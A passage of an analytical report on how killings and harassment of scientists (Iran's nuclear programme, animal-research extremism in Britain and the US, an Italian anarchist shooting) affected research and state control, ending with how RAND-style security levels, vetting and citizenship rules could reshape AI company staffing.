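Abbasi-Davani's career is the clearest evidence that attacks did not scare off senior people. Within months of surviving the 2010 attempt on his life, he became head of the Atomic Energy Organization and a vice president of Iran. He ran the organization until 2013, later sat in parliament, and said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. Israel killed him in June 2025. He had joined the Revolutionary Guards after the 1979 revolution and fought in the war with Iraq, so a younger physicist without that history might have reacted differently.

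SPND also continued after its founder's death. It had another chairman when the 2026 war began, and after he died it presumably appointed a third. But expertise is harder to replace than a chairman. The eleven men on Israel's list were 60 years old on average, and six had been senior managers at SPND. Ten had held university posts, so Iran also lost people who trained their own successors.

Iranian officials' statements about replacing the scientists should be read as official claims. One official told Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, that "Hundreds of nuclear scientists can replace those who were martyred." The president of Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, which lost five scientists, said the loss had left a gap that would take time to fill, although he insisted that it could be filled. His account is more believable because he admitted to a gap that his government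 would rather not discuss.

In 2026, university officials said that research was continuing at Shahid Beheshti University's laser institute despite heavy bomb damage, according to *Shahid Beheshti University’s laser institute continues scientific work despite US-Israeli strike* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) quotes a science ministry official who put the damage at about $1.9 billion. Even if both statements are accurate, "continues" could mean that everyone is back at work or that a few people are salvaging equipment. Neither statement includes figures for resignations or new students. Enrolment in nuclear physics and engineering before and after each period of attacks would be far better evidence of whether fear puts off recruits.

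Evidence of people refusing to take part is thin and disputed. Hosseinpour's sister said in 2014, in an interview arranged by an opposition group, that the Revolutionary Guards had killed him for declining to work on enrichment for weapons. Others blame Israel for his death, which may also have been an accident. Siegfried Hecker and Milani write in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that over four decades Iran's own government has intimidated its scientists and imprisoned some. Some scientists may have stayed despite the threat of foreign attack because leaving looked at least as dangerous. Iraq's Jafar faced the same choice, and low attrition in Iran should be interpreted with the same caution.

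Honours for the dead scientists, however, may make the work more attractive to some patriotic students. Iranian state media call them martyrs, and Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) commemorated the scientists and academics who died in both wars. During the 2025 war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informers. The Institute expects these warnings to deter recruits, which is plausible, but it gives no example of anyone who turned down a job because of them.

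### The enrichment record

IAEA inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium throughout the first two periods, and the killings had no visible effect on its growth. Iran had produced about 2,000 kilograms of low-enriched material by the start of 2010 and about 7,600 by November 2012, ten months after Ahmadi Roshan's death. In February 2010 it also began enriching some of its uranium to nearly 20%. Over roughly the same years, Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel developed together, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Output grew despite both the sabotage and the killings, but nobody can say how much faster it would have grown without them.

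Iran's stock of enriched uranium later fell steeply because Iran shipped most of it abroad under the 2015 agreement. This was the largest recorded drop before the bombing.

In January 2021, about five weeks after Fakhrizadeh died, Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20%, as the new law required. This step can fairly be linked to his death through that law. In April, Iran went to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It was reacting to sabotage at the Natanz site days earlier, a more immediate cause than his death.

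By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the government had no plans to retrieve highly enriched uranium stored underground at Isfahan, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). Inspectors have not been able to check the stock, so the record ends in June 2025, when Iran lost the most scientists.

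Even a complete record of enrichment would be a poor measure of lost weapons expertise. Enrichment is an industrial process. Once a plant works, technicians can keep thousands of centrifuges turning, and the government decides how far to enrich. Designing a weapon takes different skills, such as shaping explosives so that they squeeze the core evenly, simulating the explosion on a computer, and releasing neutrons at the right instant to start the chain reaction. Of the eleven scientists on Israel's list, the Institute found only two who had done theoretical work on centrifuges. Losing the other nine in 2015 would probably not have changed the enrichment figures.

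The lack of an Iranian bomb is not a good measure of the killings' effect either, because Iran's leaders may never have given the order to build one after 2003. In that case, the programme stopped short because of a political decision, and the killing of scientists contributed very little.

### Tobey's argument and the wider data

Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, published his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2012, and the magazine reissued it as *Overview* (2020) after Fakhrizadeh's death. He argued that killing scientists could at most delay a weapons programme, because such programmes have hundreds of key people and any country able to support one could survive losing several of them. He thought the US Army could very likely have replaced even General Groves.

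He weighed this uncertain delay against several drawbacks. The attacked state would have an excuse to cooperate less with inspectors, and would guard its secrets better because leaks could get people killed. Anger would make a negotiated settlement harder, and the state might retaliate. He also doubted that outsiders can judge which scientists matter to a weapons program. During the Second World War the United States considered kidnapping or killing Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous physicist, but Manhattan Project scientists who knew him personally had overestimated his part in the German bomb effort.

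Later events support some of this. Iran restricted inspections after 2020 and again after 2025, though it may have had other reasons both times. The prediction about negotiation looked wrong at first, because Iran reached an agreement in 2015. Tobey's claim that a programme can survive the loss of several people did not address the killing of eleven senior specialists in less than two weeks while bombs destroyed their laboratories.

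The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, who wrote the Georgia Tech article, have made the broadest study of the subject. They collected nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries did this, against nine national programmes. Since 1950, they have most often targeted scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make the attacked state want nuclear weapons more.

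That conclusion agrees with the histories of Iraq and Egypt, but it is cautious and includes no estimate of the delay in months. The cases behind it are also very mixed. They include murders as well as the Allied race to capture German scientists at the end of the Second World War, partly to employ them. And because states attack the programmes they fear most, a programme that speeds up after an attack may have been speeding up already.

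De Cauwer's *50 years of terrorism against the nuclear industry*, a review of the Global Terrorism Database published in a medical journal, covers 91 incidents, including attacks on nuclear transport and facilities as well as on scientists. It classifies them by type of attacker, target and weapon. It was not designed to test whether any programme slowed down or came under tighter state control.

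### Whether the expertise can be replaced

The Institute considers the earlier deaths disruptive but manageable, but it argues that Iran will struggle to replace the expertise lost in 2025 and expects that recovery to take far longer. David Albright, the former inspector who questioned Hamza's stories about Iraq, founded the Institute, which has followed Iran's weapons work for decades. All eleven men on Israel's list had ties to SPND, and nine had worked on the Amad Plan. The Institute reasons that because Iran was so afraid of leaks, only a few people would have known how the most sensitive parts of the programme fitted together. The bombing also destroyed a copy of the weapons archive, so the scientists' successors may have fewer documents to learn from.

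Al Majalla supports this view with a 1995 theory from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They argued that weapons designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which designers gain by experience and cannot fully write down. An engineer with a diagram of linked centrifuges knows what to build but can learn why it keeps failing only through practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if designers stopped passing this knowledge on, nuclear weapons could in effect be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them later would have to partly reinvent them.

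Abbasi-Davani argued the opposite in April 2025, two months before he died. He said that nuclear knowledge was spread across universities and research centres throughout Iran and did not depend on the Atomic Energy Organization or on particular sites. As a government loyalist he had a motive to say this, but the 2003 memoranda describe managers deliberately spreading and recording the work, and Jordan and Whitlark think thousands more scientists may remain. Iran could also seek help abroad. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected with SPND visited Russian military research institutes at least twice in 2024, seeking laser technology that would help them check a bomb design without testing it.

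The two sides are partly talking about different knowledge. Thousands of Iranians may understand nuclear physics or run enrichment equipment, but very few have tested parts of a weapon. Al Majalla takes a position between the two, concluding that the deaths set the weapons work back by years but that the knowledge would be lost only if a whole generation passed none of it on. Iran still has surviving scientists and students taught by those who died. The estimate of "years" is a judgement that cannot be checked while inspectors are shut out.

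The 2026 war made the effect of losing people even harder to separate from the effect of damage to facilities. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, by Ailin Vilches Arguello, says the Institute found in May that strikes on facilities and the deaths of key staff had together badly set back Iran's weapons work. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Institute's satellite images showed little new damage at the enrichment plants but many hits on sites connected with building a weapon. One target, on 3 March, was a partly underground complex where, according to the Israeli military, nuclear scientists were developing key components. If that is accurate, Iran had found people to carry on the work less than nine months after Israel killed its most experienced specialists.

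## Scientists attacked by domestic extremists

The governments of Germany, Iraq and Iran already ran their research programmes when foreign enemies attacked the scientists, so those cases cannot show whether violence brings private research under state control. Animal research in Britain and the United States is a better test because universities and companies employed the scientists, the attackers were mostly fellow citizens, and the state could have taken much more control. Campaigners have opposed animal experiments for more than a century, most of them peacefully. From the 1970s a few were willing to commit crimes, and by about 2000 British ministers saw them as a threat to a whole industry.

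### The state as banker and insurer

Huntingdon Life Sciences, in Cambridgeshire, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies, which needed the results to satisfy regulators. Before the violent campaign began, allegations in 1997 about animal care and laboratory practice cost it orders, and new investors had to rescue it in 1998, according to the 2008 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of its parent company, Life Sciences Research. In November 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which aimed to close the company within three years. Some supporters only demonstrated, but others harassed employees, and attackers assaulted two senior managers.

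The government first paid for more policing. Walgate reported in *Animal rights versus commercial freedom* that Jack Straw, the home secretary, had confirmed a special payment of £1 million to the Cambridgeshire police and was considering new laws.

By the summer of 2001 Huntingdon also had no commercial bank in Britain, because extremists had intimidated bank staff. The Department of Trade and Industry therefore handled the company's banking through the department's own accounts at the Bank of England, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament. In the same record, the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said that Huntingdon would get no overdraft and would repay the direct costs, and that the government did not intend to become a "supplier of last resort" for companies in temporary difficulty.

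Seventeen months later the department was insuring Huntingdon too. *Huntingdon bail-out*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports that the company's broker had withdrawn and that the government had never before insured a commercial firm except against terrorism. Hewitt argued in Hansard (2002) that commercial damage to such companies would seriously harm British medical research. Huntingdon again paid the full cost, but the department accepted possible liabilities (Hansard, 2003), so taxpayers might have had to cover a large claim.

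This help fits none of the scale's five levels. The private company could not do without the government's help, so the government could have demanded a say in its research or staffing in return. Hewitt mentioned no such condition in her answers to Parliament. She presented the help as a way to keep a lawful business running, and the company's managers stayed in charge.

### Cambridge gives up and Oxford finishes

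The University of Cambridge wanted to build a centre for brain research on primates, on a site where it had kept large animals for more than 30 years. The district council refused permission because it expected protests to block nearby roads and endanger the public. At the planning inquiry, Chief Inspector Steve Pearl, who led the policing of animal rights protests in the county, testified for the council about earlier demonstrations against Huntingdon. Mark Matfield, who ran a group that campaigned for animal research and testified for the university, thought the danger was greatly exaggerated. *Primate neuroscience centre public inquiry* is his account of the hearing.

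The government's chief scientist and the science minister had called the centre nationally important, and in November 2003 the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, overruled planning officials and approved it. By then the project was £8 million over budget, according to *Primate centre's future in doubt* (Fazackerley, 2003). The university abandoned the project two months after Prescott approved it.

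The official notice, Cambridge University Reporter's *Primate Research Facility at 307 Huntingdon Road* (2004), cites "unacceptable financial risk", due largely to planning delays that protesters had partly caused. The estimated cost had also risen from £24 million to £32 million, for building as well as security, and the university expected a £19 million deficit over two years, according to The Independent's *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre*. Fazackerley (2004), in *Primate centre 'was set to fail'*, reported that Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, blamed the choice of such an exposed site. Fear of extremists clearly raised the cost and lengthened the delay, but a richer university with a better site might have gone ahead.

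Construction of Oxford's new animal laboratory began in 2003 and stopped in July 2004, when the main contractor withdrew. *Activists halt Oxford lab* (Hunter) reports that scientists blamed intimidation, although the contractor's parent company said only that it and the university had agreed to part. Work resumed after 16 months. The building opened in November 2008, according to *Oxford opens animal lab* (Dolgin, 2008).

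Cambridge had failed to find partners to share its financial risk, but the government offered Oxford money. In February 2005 the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, promised help with the extra security costs but would not say how much (Times Higher Education, *Cash to combat intimidation*, 2005). A year later, *Public cash to secure future of animal labs* (Times Higher Education, 2006) reported that unnamed people at Oxford put the commitment at up to £100 million, about five times the original cost of the building. Oxford's spokeswoman did not confirm the figure. In the same article, a senior figure at another university said that ministers had offered to underwrite its security costs as well. Even a much smaller sum for Oxford would have been a level 2 measure, since it paid for protecting a site and left the university to decide what research to do there.

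The 16-month halt delayed construction, but Oxford's scientists could continue working in their older animal facilities, so their research was probably delayed much less.

### Injunctions, a police unit and new offences

In April 2003, without waiting for Parliament, Huntingdon persuaded the High Court to ban protesters from coming within 50 yards of its employees' homes and to set up similar zones around its laboratories. About two dozen other organisations later obtained injunctions of this kind. Oxford's, granted in November 2004, still allowed a weekly demonstration near the site (Pincock, 2005, *Oxford resumes building animal lab*).

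In March 2004 police chiefs created the National Extremism Tactical Co-ordination Unit to help laboratories withstand protests. They put Pearl in charge, who had told the Cambridge inquiry how disruptive protests could be. The unit trained local officers, advised companies, analysed reports of incidents and coordinated what police told the media. The national counter-terrorism budget funded it, according to RUSI's *Combating animal rights extremism in the UK*. This was a mild form of securitization, but it directed exceptional attention at campaigners and gave laboratories advice. The unit lasted until 2011, according to Statewatch's *UK*.

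Ordinary enforcement also increased. Police told ministers they had arrested 117 animal rights activists in the first four months of 2004, up from 15 in the same months of 2003 (Hansard, 2004). In July, the Home Office's *Protecting people from animal rights extremists* proposed letting police arrest people who protested outside someone's home and ban them from the area for three months.

The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 then created two offences specifically to protect animal research, under the heading *Protection of activities of certain organisations*. Section 146 covers intimidating people connected with an animal research organisation. Section 145, which is more unusual, applies to someone who intends to harm such an organisation and commits or threatens an unlawful act likely to make another person break, end or refuse a contract. The maximum sentence is five years.

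The unlawful act can be a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong, such as trespass, for which the victim would normally sue. The lawyer Benjamin Newton objected that the section therefore turned minor misconduct into a grave offence and gave one industry protection that others lacked (Newton, in *Off balance*). The government replied that people could still campaign lawfully against animal research but had no right to use intimidation or violence, according to PharmaTimes' *New measures to curb animal extremists*. This addresses the fear of a ban on protest, since persuading a supplier by lawful means remained legal, but not Newton's complaint about proportion. Someone who trespassed at a laboratory's supplier might risk prison, while the same trespass at another business would lead only to a civil claim.

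### Why the attacks declined

The attacks fell sharply, but the new offences can explain only part of the decline. Demonstrations at the homes of scientists and executives fell from 259 in 2003 to 57 in 2005, according to The Pharma Letter's *Sharp drop in UK animal extremist attacks* (2007). The Independent reported only 20 in 2006. Most of that decline came before the offences took effect in mid-2005 or within a few months afterwards. Injunctions and arrests had started earlier.

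The figures come from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which had lobbied for government action and had some interest in showing that it worked. Other figures from the association show similar declines. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New law halves UK animal extremist attacks* (2006) reported that incidents of property damage fell from 177 in 2004 to 85 in 2005, although the association still complained of violent attacks on individuals. The number of organisations that gave up their links with animal research under pressure fell from 103 in 2005 to 39 in 2006. Despite the new law, a Staffordshire family that bred guinea pigs for laboratories announced in August 2005 that it would close its farm.

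Some people in the animal rights movement thought that the desecration of a grave connected with that farm had lost them public support. Pearl said that court orders had driven extremists to other European countries. A fall in British incidents therefore overstates the fall across Europe.

In May 2007 police arrested 32 people, including SHAC's leaders. Seven defendants received prison sentences of four to 11 years in January 2009. SHAC disbanded in 2014 without having closed Huntingdon. The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon* credits legislation, injunctions and the arrests with breaking the movement. Violent activity against animal research in Britain had almost disappeared by 2014, according to Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence*.

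### Two researchers at UCLA

Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used macaque monkeys to study how the brain processes what the eyes see. In August 2006 he told activists that he would stop using animals. The university confirmed that he had sent an email titled "You win", according to Daily Bruin's *Researcher vows to stop using animals* (2006). UPI (2006), citing the activists, reported that he asked them to leave his family alone. Extremists had tried to attack a colleague's home that summer.

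Fear seems to be the main reason for his decision. In *Discuss, don't threaten, research* (2006), a letter published in the Daily Bruin, his colleagues wrote that extremists had forced him to abandon research that might have helped in developing visual implants. But the university saw no sign that he planned to leave, and he remained a professor there, so resignation figures would not have included him. Similarly, a count of departures from AI companies would not include a frightened researcher who stayed at the same company but moved to less controversial work.

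David Jentsch, another UCLA neuroscientist, experimented on monkeys to study addiction and other disorders. After extremists destroyed his car in March 2009, he said he would continue and helped to organise a rally that brought hundreds of people onto the campus in support of animal research. The organisers called themselves UCLA Pro-Test, after an Oxford student group that had held a similar demonstration in 2006. According to *Summary 15* (Evans, 2009), a student's summary of an interview in *Nature*, Ringach was also speaking publicly by September 2009, urging scientists to explain why they needed animals.

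Two people are too few to show how researchers generally react, and these two had different families and faced different campaigns. But the rally suggests that colleagues can make it easier for a threatened scientist to carry on by defending the work in public. A government or employer that responded to threats by making everyone's work secret would weaken this support.

### American laws to protect researchers

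President George W. Bush signed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act on 27 November 2006, three months after Ringach stopped. Members of Congress had introduced it in October 2005, so his case cannot have prompted it. According to BioEd Online, lobbyists for animal research had been complaining that the existing 1992 federal law was "antiquated".

The Act makes it a crime to damage property, or put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, in order to damage or interfere with an "animal enterprise", which includes farms, zoos and pet shops as well as laboratories. It also protects people and companies connected with such an enterprise. In March 2006 a jury had already convicted SHAC's American branch and six of its members under the old law and other federal laws. The six received sentences of up to six years.

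Civil-liberties groups objected that the law's use of the word "terrorism" could frighten people out of lawful protest, and that "interfering" with a business might describe any successful boycott. Supporters pointed to clauses that exempt lawful boycotts, as well as peaceful picketing and other speech the First Amendment protects. The courts have mostly left the law standing. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed charges against four activists in California because the indictment did not explain what each had done. In 2014 an appeals court rejected a challenge by five other activists because they had not shown a real risk of prosecution. The court did not settle whether the law had already made people more cautious about protesting, which was the harm the activists alleged.

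California passed its own law in September 2008, after a year in which extremists attacked researchers' families in Santa Cruz. The Researcher Protection Act made it a misdemeanour to publish information about an academic researcher or the researcher's close family, intending that someone imminently use it to commit a violent crime or threaten one. It also created a trespass offence for entering a researcher's residential property to interfere with academic freedom.

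Three members of UCLA's law school argued that punishing speech might push activists towards violence as a way of being heard, and called for more openness about what happens to the animals (Kapelovitz, Ryther and Bryant, 2008, *Laws should protect animals*). But criticising a named professor's experiments is not enough for a conviction, because prosecutors have to prove that the publisher intended an imminent crime. That requirement makes the law narrow and probably hard to use. The attack on Jentsch came six months after the law, but similar attacks had happened before it, so this is poor evidence that the law provoked anyone. The attack is also a reason to doubt the claim by Huntingdon's parent company that the federal Act had caused a decline in criminal activity.

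Both laws are level 1 measures. A legislature could copy them for AI companies, which would gain protection without accepting secrecy rules or vetting.

### What scientists told *Nature*

In January 2011 the journal *Nature* emailed about 20,000 biologists to invite them to answer an anonymous survey on animal research. They could enter a prize draw whether or not they took part. Only 980 replied, or about 5%. Of these, 689 experimented on animals. The survey asked them whether activists had ever had a bad effect on them, or on anyone they knew, during their careers. Those who answered yes then had to say whether they had changed the direction or practice of their research as a result. Cressey (2011), in *Animal research*, gives these results by region:

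| Region | Animal researchers | Affected, or knew someone who was | Changed their research as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 179 | 54 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 12 | 1 |
| Other Europe | 216 | 57 | 9 |
| Rest of the world | 258 | 46 | 8 |
| Total | 689 | 169 | 26 |

About a quarter of the animal researchers had therefore been affected or knew someone who had. About 15% of that group, or less than 4% of all the animal researchers who replied, had changed their research. More researchers had changed their work because of their own consciences than because of activists. In answer to a separate question, 107 said they had once had misgivings about the role of animals in their research, and 54 had changed what they were doing.

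The survey question does not fully support the statement in *Nature*'s summary of the article that nearly a quarter of biologists "say they have been affected". The question also covered people the respondents knew, so one attack on a well-known professor could produce dozens of positive answers. In Britain, half of the 30 respondents who did not work with animals answered yes, a higher share than among those who did work with them, presumably because many of them knew the same few victims. The question about changed research is also vague, since a change of "practice" might mean ending research on monkeys or only locking a door.

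The survey's largest weakness is that the people who answered may not be representative. People with strong feelings or a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, which would make harassment look more common than it was. Frightened people may have deleted the email, which would make it look less common. *Nature* had already warned that an earlier poll, with 1,682 responses, was a snapshot and "not intended to be a rigorous scientific study" (Nature's *Scientists' attitudes to animal research*).

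Even if everyone had responded, a survey sent to biologists in 2011 would have missed many who had left biology because of threats, and anyone who had chosen another subject as a student. It included 291 biologists who did not work with animals, and 59 of them had been affected or knew someone who had. Only five of the 59 said activists had influenced their choice of research. This suggests that fear diverted few people within biology, but the numbers are very small and the survey did not cover people outside the field.

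The poll also shows that fear of activists can persist after the danger has declined. Of the British respondents, 38% thought activism against researchers had fallen over the previous five years, compared with 7% of Americans. Yet 79% of the British respondents agreed that activists were a real threat to essential research, compared with 68% of Americans. *Highlights from Nature's Q&A* (2011), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, describes the same contrast. Memories of the worst years may explain the contrast, but only 66 people in Britain replied.

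### Staffing at Huntingdon

Huntingdon's workforce grew during the worst of the campaign. According to Life Sciences Research, it employed 1,315 people at the end of 2000 and 1,387 a year later. It had 1,467 employees at the end of 2003, according to the Life Sciences Research report for that year, and 1,648 in 2008. Most of the growth was in Britain, where the number rose from 1,093 to 1,303. The company described its staff turnover as relatively low.

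These figures are good evidence against a mass exodus, but they do not measure how many people left out of fear. Each year's report gives only the total on one day, which doesn't show how many staff quit and were replaced. Part of the rise was recovery from job cuts Huntingdon had made before 2000, and drug companies were also sending more of their testing to outside contractors. The phrase "relatively low" is the company's own description to investors. Nancy Rothwell, a physiologist who defended animal research, credited the company's survival to "the resilience of its staff and strong government support" in Physiology News.

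Huntingdon invited journalists, schools and local groups into its laboratories, because its managers thought openness would win support. The LessWrong post against violence, by contrast, predicted that attacked AI laboratories would shut outsiders out. But Huntingdon was a commercial company whose reputation had suffered from hidden abuses, so it had an unusually strong reason to be open. Many individual researchers had meanwhile kept quiet about their work for years.

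Losses continued after the worst violence ended. In 2015 Nikos Logothetis, a prominent neuroscientist at a Max Planck institute in Germany, decided to stop experimenting on primates after a campaign against him. Society for Neuroscience's *SfN Submits Letter to the Editor to Science* (2015) called it "deeply troubling" that extremists would stop an important line of research. He later moved to China, where he could work on primates again, so his case would count as a loss for Germany but only an interruption for the field.

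### Soldiers in Italy

In Italy, two men shot and wounded Roberto Adinolfi, the chief executive of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, on 7 May 2012. An anarchist group claimed responsibility. The interior minister, Anna Maria Cancellieri, ordered a higher alert at sensitive sites across the country and said soldiers could guard some of them, according to AFP's *Italy boosts security fearing more anarchist attacks* (2012).

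Some reports treated the army deployment as already decided. Stratfor's *Italy Addresses Escalating Security Problems* (2012) describes an announcement that the army would protect Equitalia, the tax collection agency, and Finmeccanica, the defence group that owned Ansaldo, but adds that nobody had confirmed the deployment and few details were available. DW's *Italian army on stand-by* (2012) says only that the prime minister had not ruled it out.

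After a national security committee met on 17 May, the interior ministry said that 18,000 police officers were protecting 14,000 sites and that more than 2,000 were guarding about 550 people, according to AFP's *Italy deploys police to protect 550 people after shooting* (2012). These are national totals, and there is no sign that the shooting accounted for most of them. The measure most clearly tied to Ansaldo was closer surveillance of Finmeccanica's sites, which the Los Angeles Times' *Fearing anarchist attacks, Italy tightens security* (2012) reported. It is unclear whether soldiers ever guarded Ansaldo, or for how long.

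Posting soldiers at Ansaldo's gates would not have been a big change for Italy. In July 2008 the government had authorised 3,000 soldiers to patrol cities and guard detention centres and other sensitive sites for an initial six months from 4 August (Statewatch (2012)). It renewed and extended the deployment a year later. Equitalia had also suffered about a dozen attacks since December 2011, amid anger over austerity, so the alert was only partly a response to the shooting of one executive.

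The guards did not end the threats. In July the same anarchist group sent threatening letters to a former Ansaldo executive, according to World Nuclear News' *Anarchists threaten former Ansaldo executive* (2012). Police arrested two suspects in September, and a court in Genoa convicted them the following year. The effect on the company's work is hard to judge, because any loss of business or staff might have been due to the June 2011 referendum, in which Italians voted against a return to nuclear power.

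### Which levels governments reached

The United States responded in a similar way to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose victims between 1978 and 1995 included computer scientists. The government formed a joint task force of the FBI, the postal inspectors and the federal firearms agency, but did not take control of computer science. The task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff and offered a $1 million reward. Police arrested Kaczynski in 1996, and he received a life sentence.

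None of these democracies went beyond level 2 in response to domestic attacks on scientists or technology executives. Most of their measures were level 1, including the laws with "terrorism" in their names. Britain's support for Oxford and Italy's surveillance of company sites were level 2. Even if Italian soldiers guarded Ansaldo's buildings, its managers would still have run the company.

Parliament created the licensing system for British animal researchers in 1986, long before SHAC existed, to regulate how scientists treat animals. Each person who carried out regulated procedures had to hold a Home Office licence, and inspectors made 20 visits to Huntingdon's British laboratories in 2008. The system was not a response to violence, although it can look like the staff vetting of level 3.

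The British government's main measures restricted protesters and left hiring to employers. The government had a reason to vet staff for security, because activists had worked undercover in laboratories. One group showed a video from inside a Cambridge primate laboratory at the planning inquiry.

AI companies cannot rely on similar restraint from governments. None of the attacks on animal researchers described here killed anyone, and no government wanted to run a drug-testing laboratory or feared that a rival power would steal the laboratory's results. Ministers could provide Huntingdon with a bank account and ask only that it cover the cost. A government that already wanted influence over AI models would have much more reason to attach conditions to its help.

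## What security rules would do to AI staffing and speed

If a government attached conditions to its help, those conditions would change AI researchers' jobs. Suppose an engineer on a work visa trains models for a private company in San Francisco. At level 3 she would have to pass a background check, and the state would have a say in which colleagues she could talk to. At level 4 officials might also decide which projects came first. At level 5 the state would run the programme and might become her employer.

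AI companies are already preparing for some of these rules, mainly because they fear foreign spies.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used scale for AI security. Its levels, SL1 to SL5, rate a company by the most capable attacker it could probably stop. They don't measure state control, since a company could reach SL3 voluntarily.

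RAND designed the scale for model weights, which a company can lock up on a few servers. Research methods are harder to protect because they are also in messages, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each level would require for methods. The table combines some of its rules with the attackers' budgets summarised in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario.

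| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget | New rules a researcher would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Very few |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring of behaviour, no personal devices |
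| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | Strict travel policies, review of publications, duty to report relationships |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that the companies had not yet reached SL3. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with private money a company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. Dean, by contrast, imagined a top-priority government effort getting from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, at least for protecting model weights.

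The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading companies, wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029. Its draft rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and chips with built-in protection. A government that demanded SL5 after an attack would have to wait for those measures, but it could impose vetting and travel rules much sooner. Staff might therefore work under these rules long before their company reached SL5.

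### The background check

A government clearance goes much further than an ordinary employer's check of an applicant's criminal record and past jobs. According to Gekker and colleagues, investigators look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may use a polygraph. Lying to them can have legal consequences beyond losing the job.

Gekker and colleagues want the government to adapt this system for AI companies. They cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who got American technology jobs with stolen identities. The options they describe include giving researchers in sensitive roles ordinary clearances, or doing a narrower investigation, for instance into links with foreign intelligence services, without a formal clearance. The narrower check would probably lose fewer people,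 since a researcher with no such links may still not want an official to read about her therapy.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness, and it was not among their ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues also warn that excessive vetting can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies, so they have little reason to exaggerate these drawbacks.

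The Task Force's draft describes what companies could do without the state. Companies would sort all jobs into five tiers and have all staff fill in a questionnaire modelled on the federal clearance form. Staff in the third tier would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth would give notice of their travel, and those in the fifth would accept restrictions that continued after they left. Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 in the highest. But a private employer can screen staff using only the records it may lawfully see, and the Task Force doubts that this is enough against a foreign intelligence service.

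### Citizenship

The engineer's citizenship could matter more than anything in her past, because normally only US citizens can get a clearance. That excludes permanent residents as well as people on visas. In rare cases the government gives a non-citizen with unusual skills a Limited Access Authorization, which covers particular information classified no higher than Secret. She could apply for citizenship, but she would first need permanent residence and would then usually have to wait five years to qualify.

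A company could not easily adopt a citizens-only rule by itself. US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and it protects many permanent residents and refugees from discrimination by citizenship. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that some strict security measures might be discriminatory unless the government required them. An official order would remove that obstacle, so under level 3 a company could lose foreign staff whom it would have had to keep if it ran its own security.

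The number of people this would affect is uncertain because the available figures count birthplaces or students and give little information about the citizenship of staff at frontier companies. The first 11 people Meta named to its superintelligence team were all immigrants, seven of them born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a 2019 sample of 675 leading AI researchers. Of the 100 who were of Chinese origin and worked at American institutions, most had stayed in the United States.

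The universities that train future researchers depend even more on foreigners. About 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related subjects in the United States are from other countries, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. Non-citizens also earn most American doctorates in these fields, Lawfare reports.

These figures suggest that a citizens-only rule would hurt every leading American company, but they don't measure the share of foreign nationals at OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of Meta's immigrants may be citizens by now, and some of the students will go home, so turning the figures into a percentage would be guesswork.

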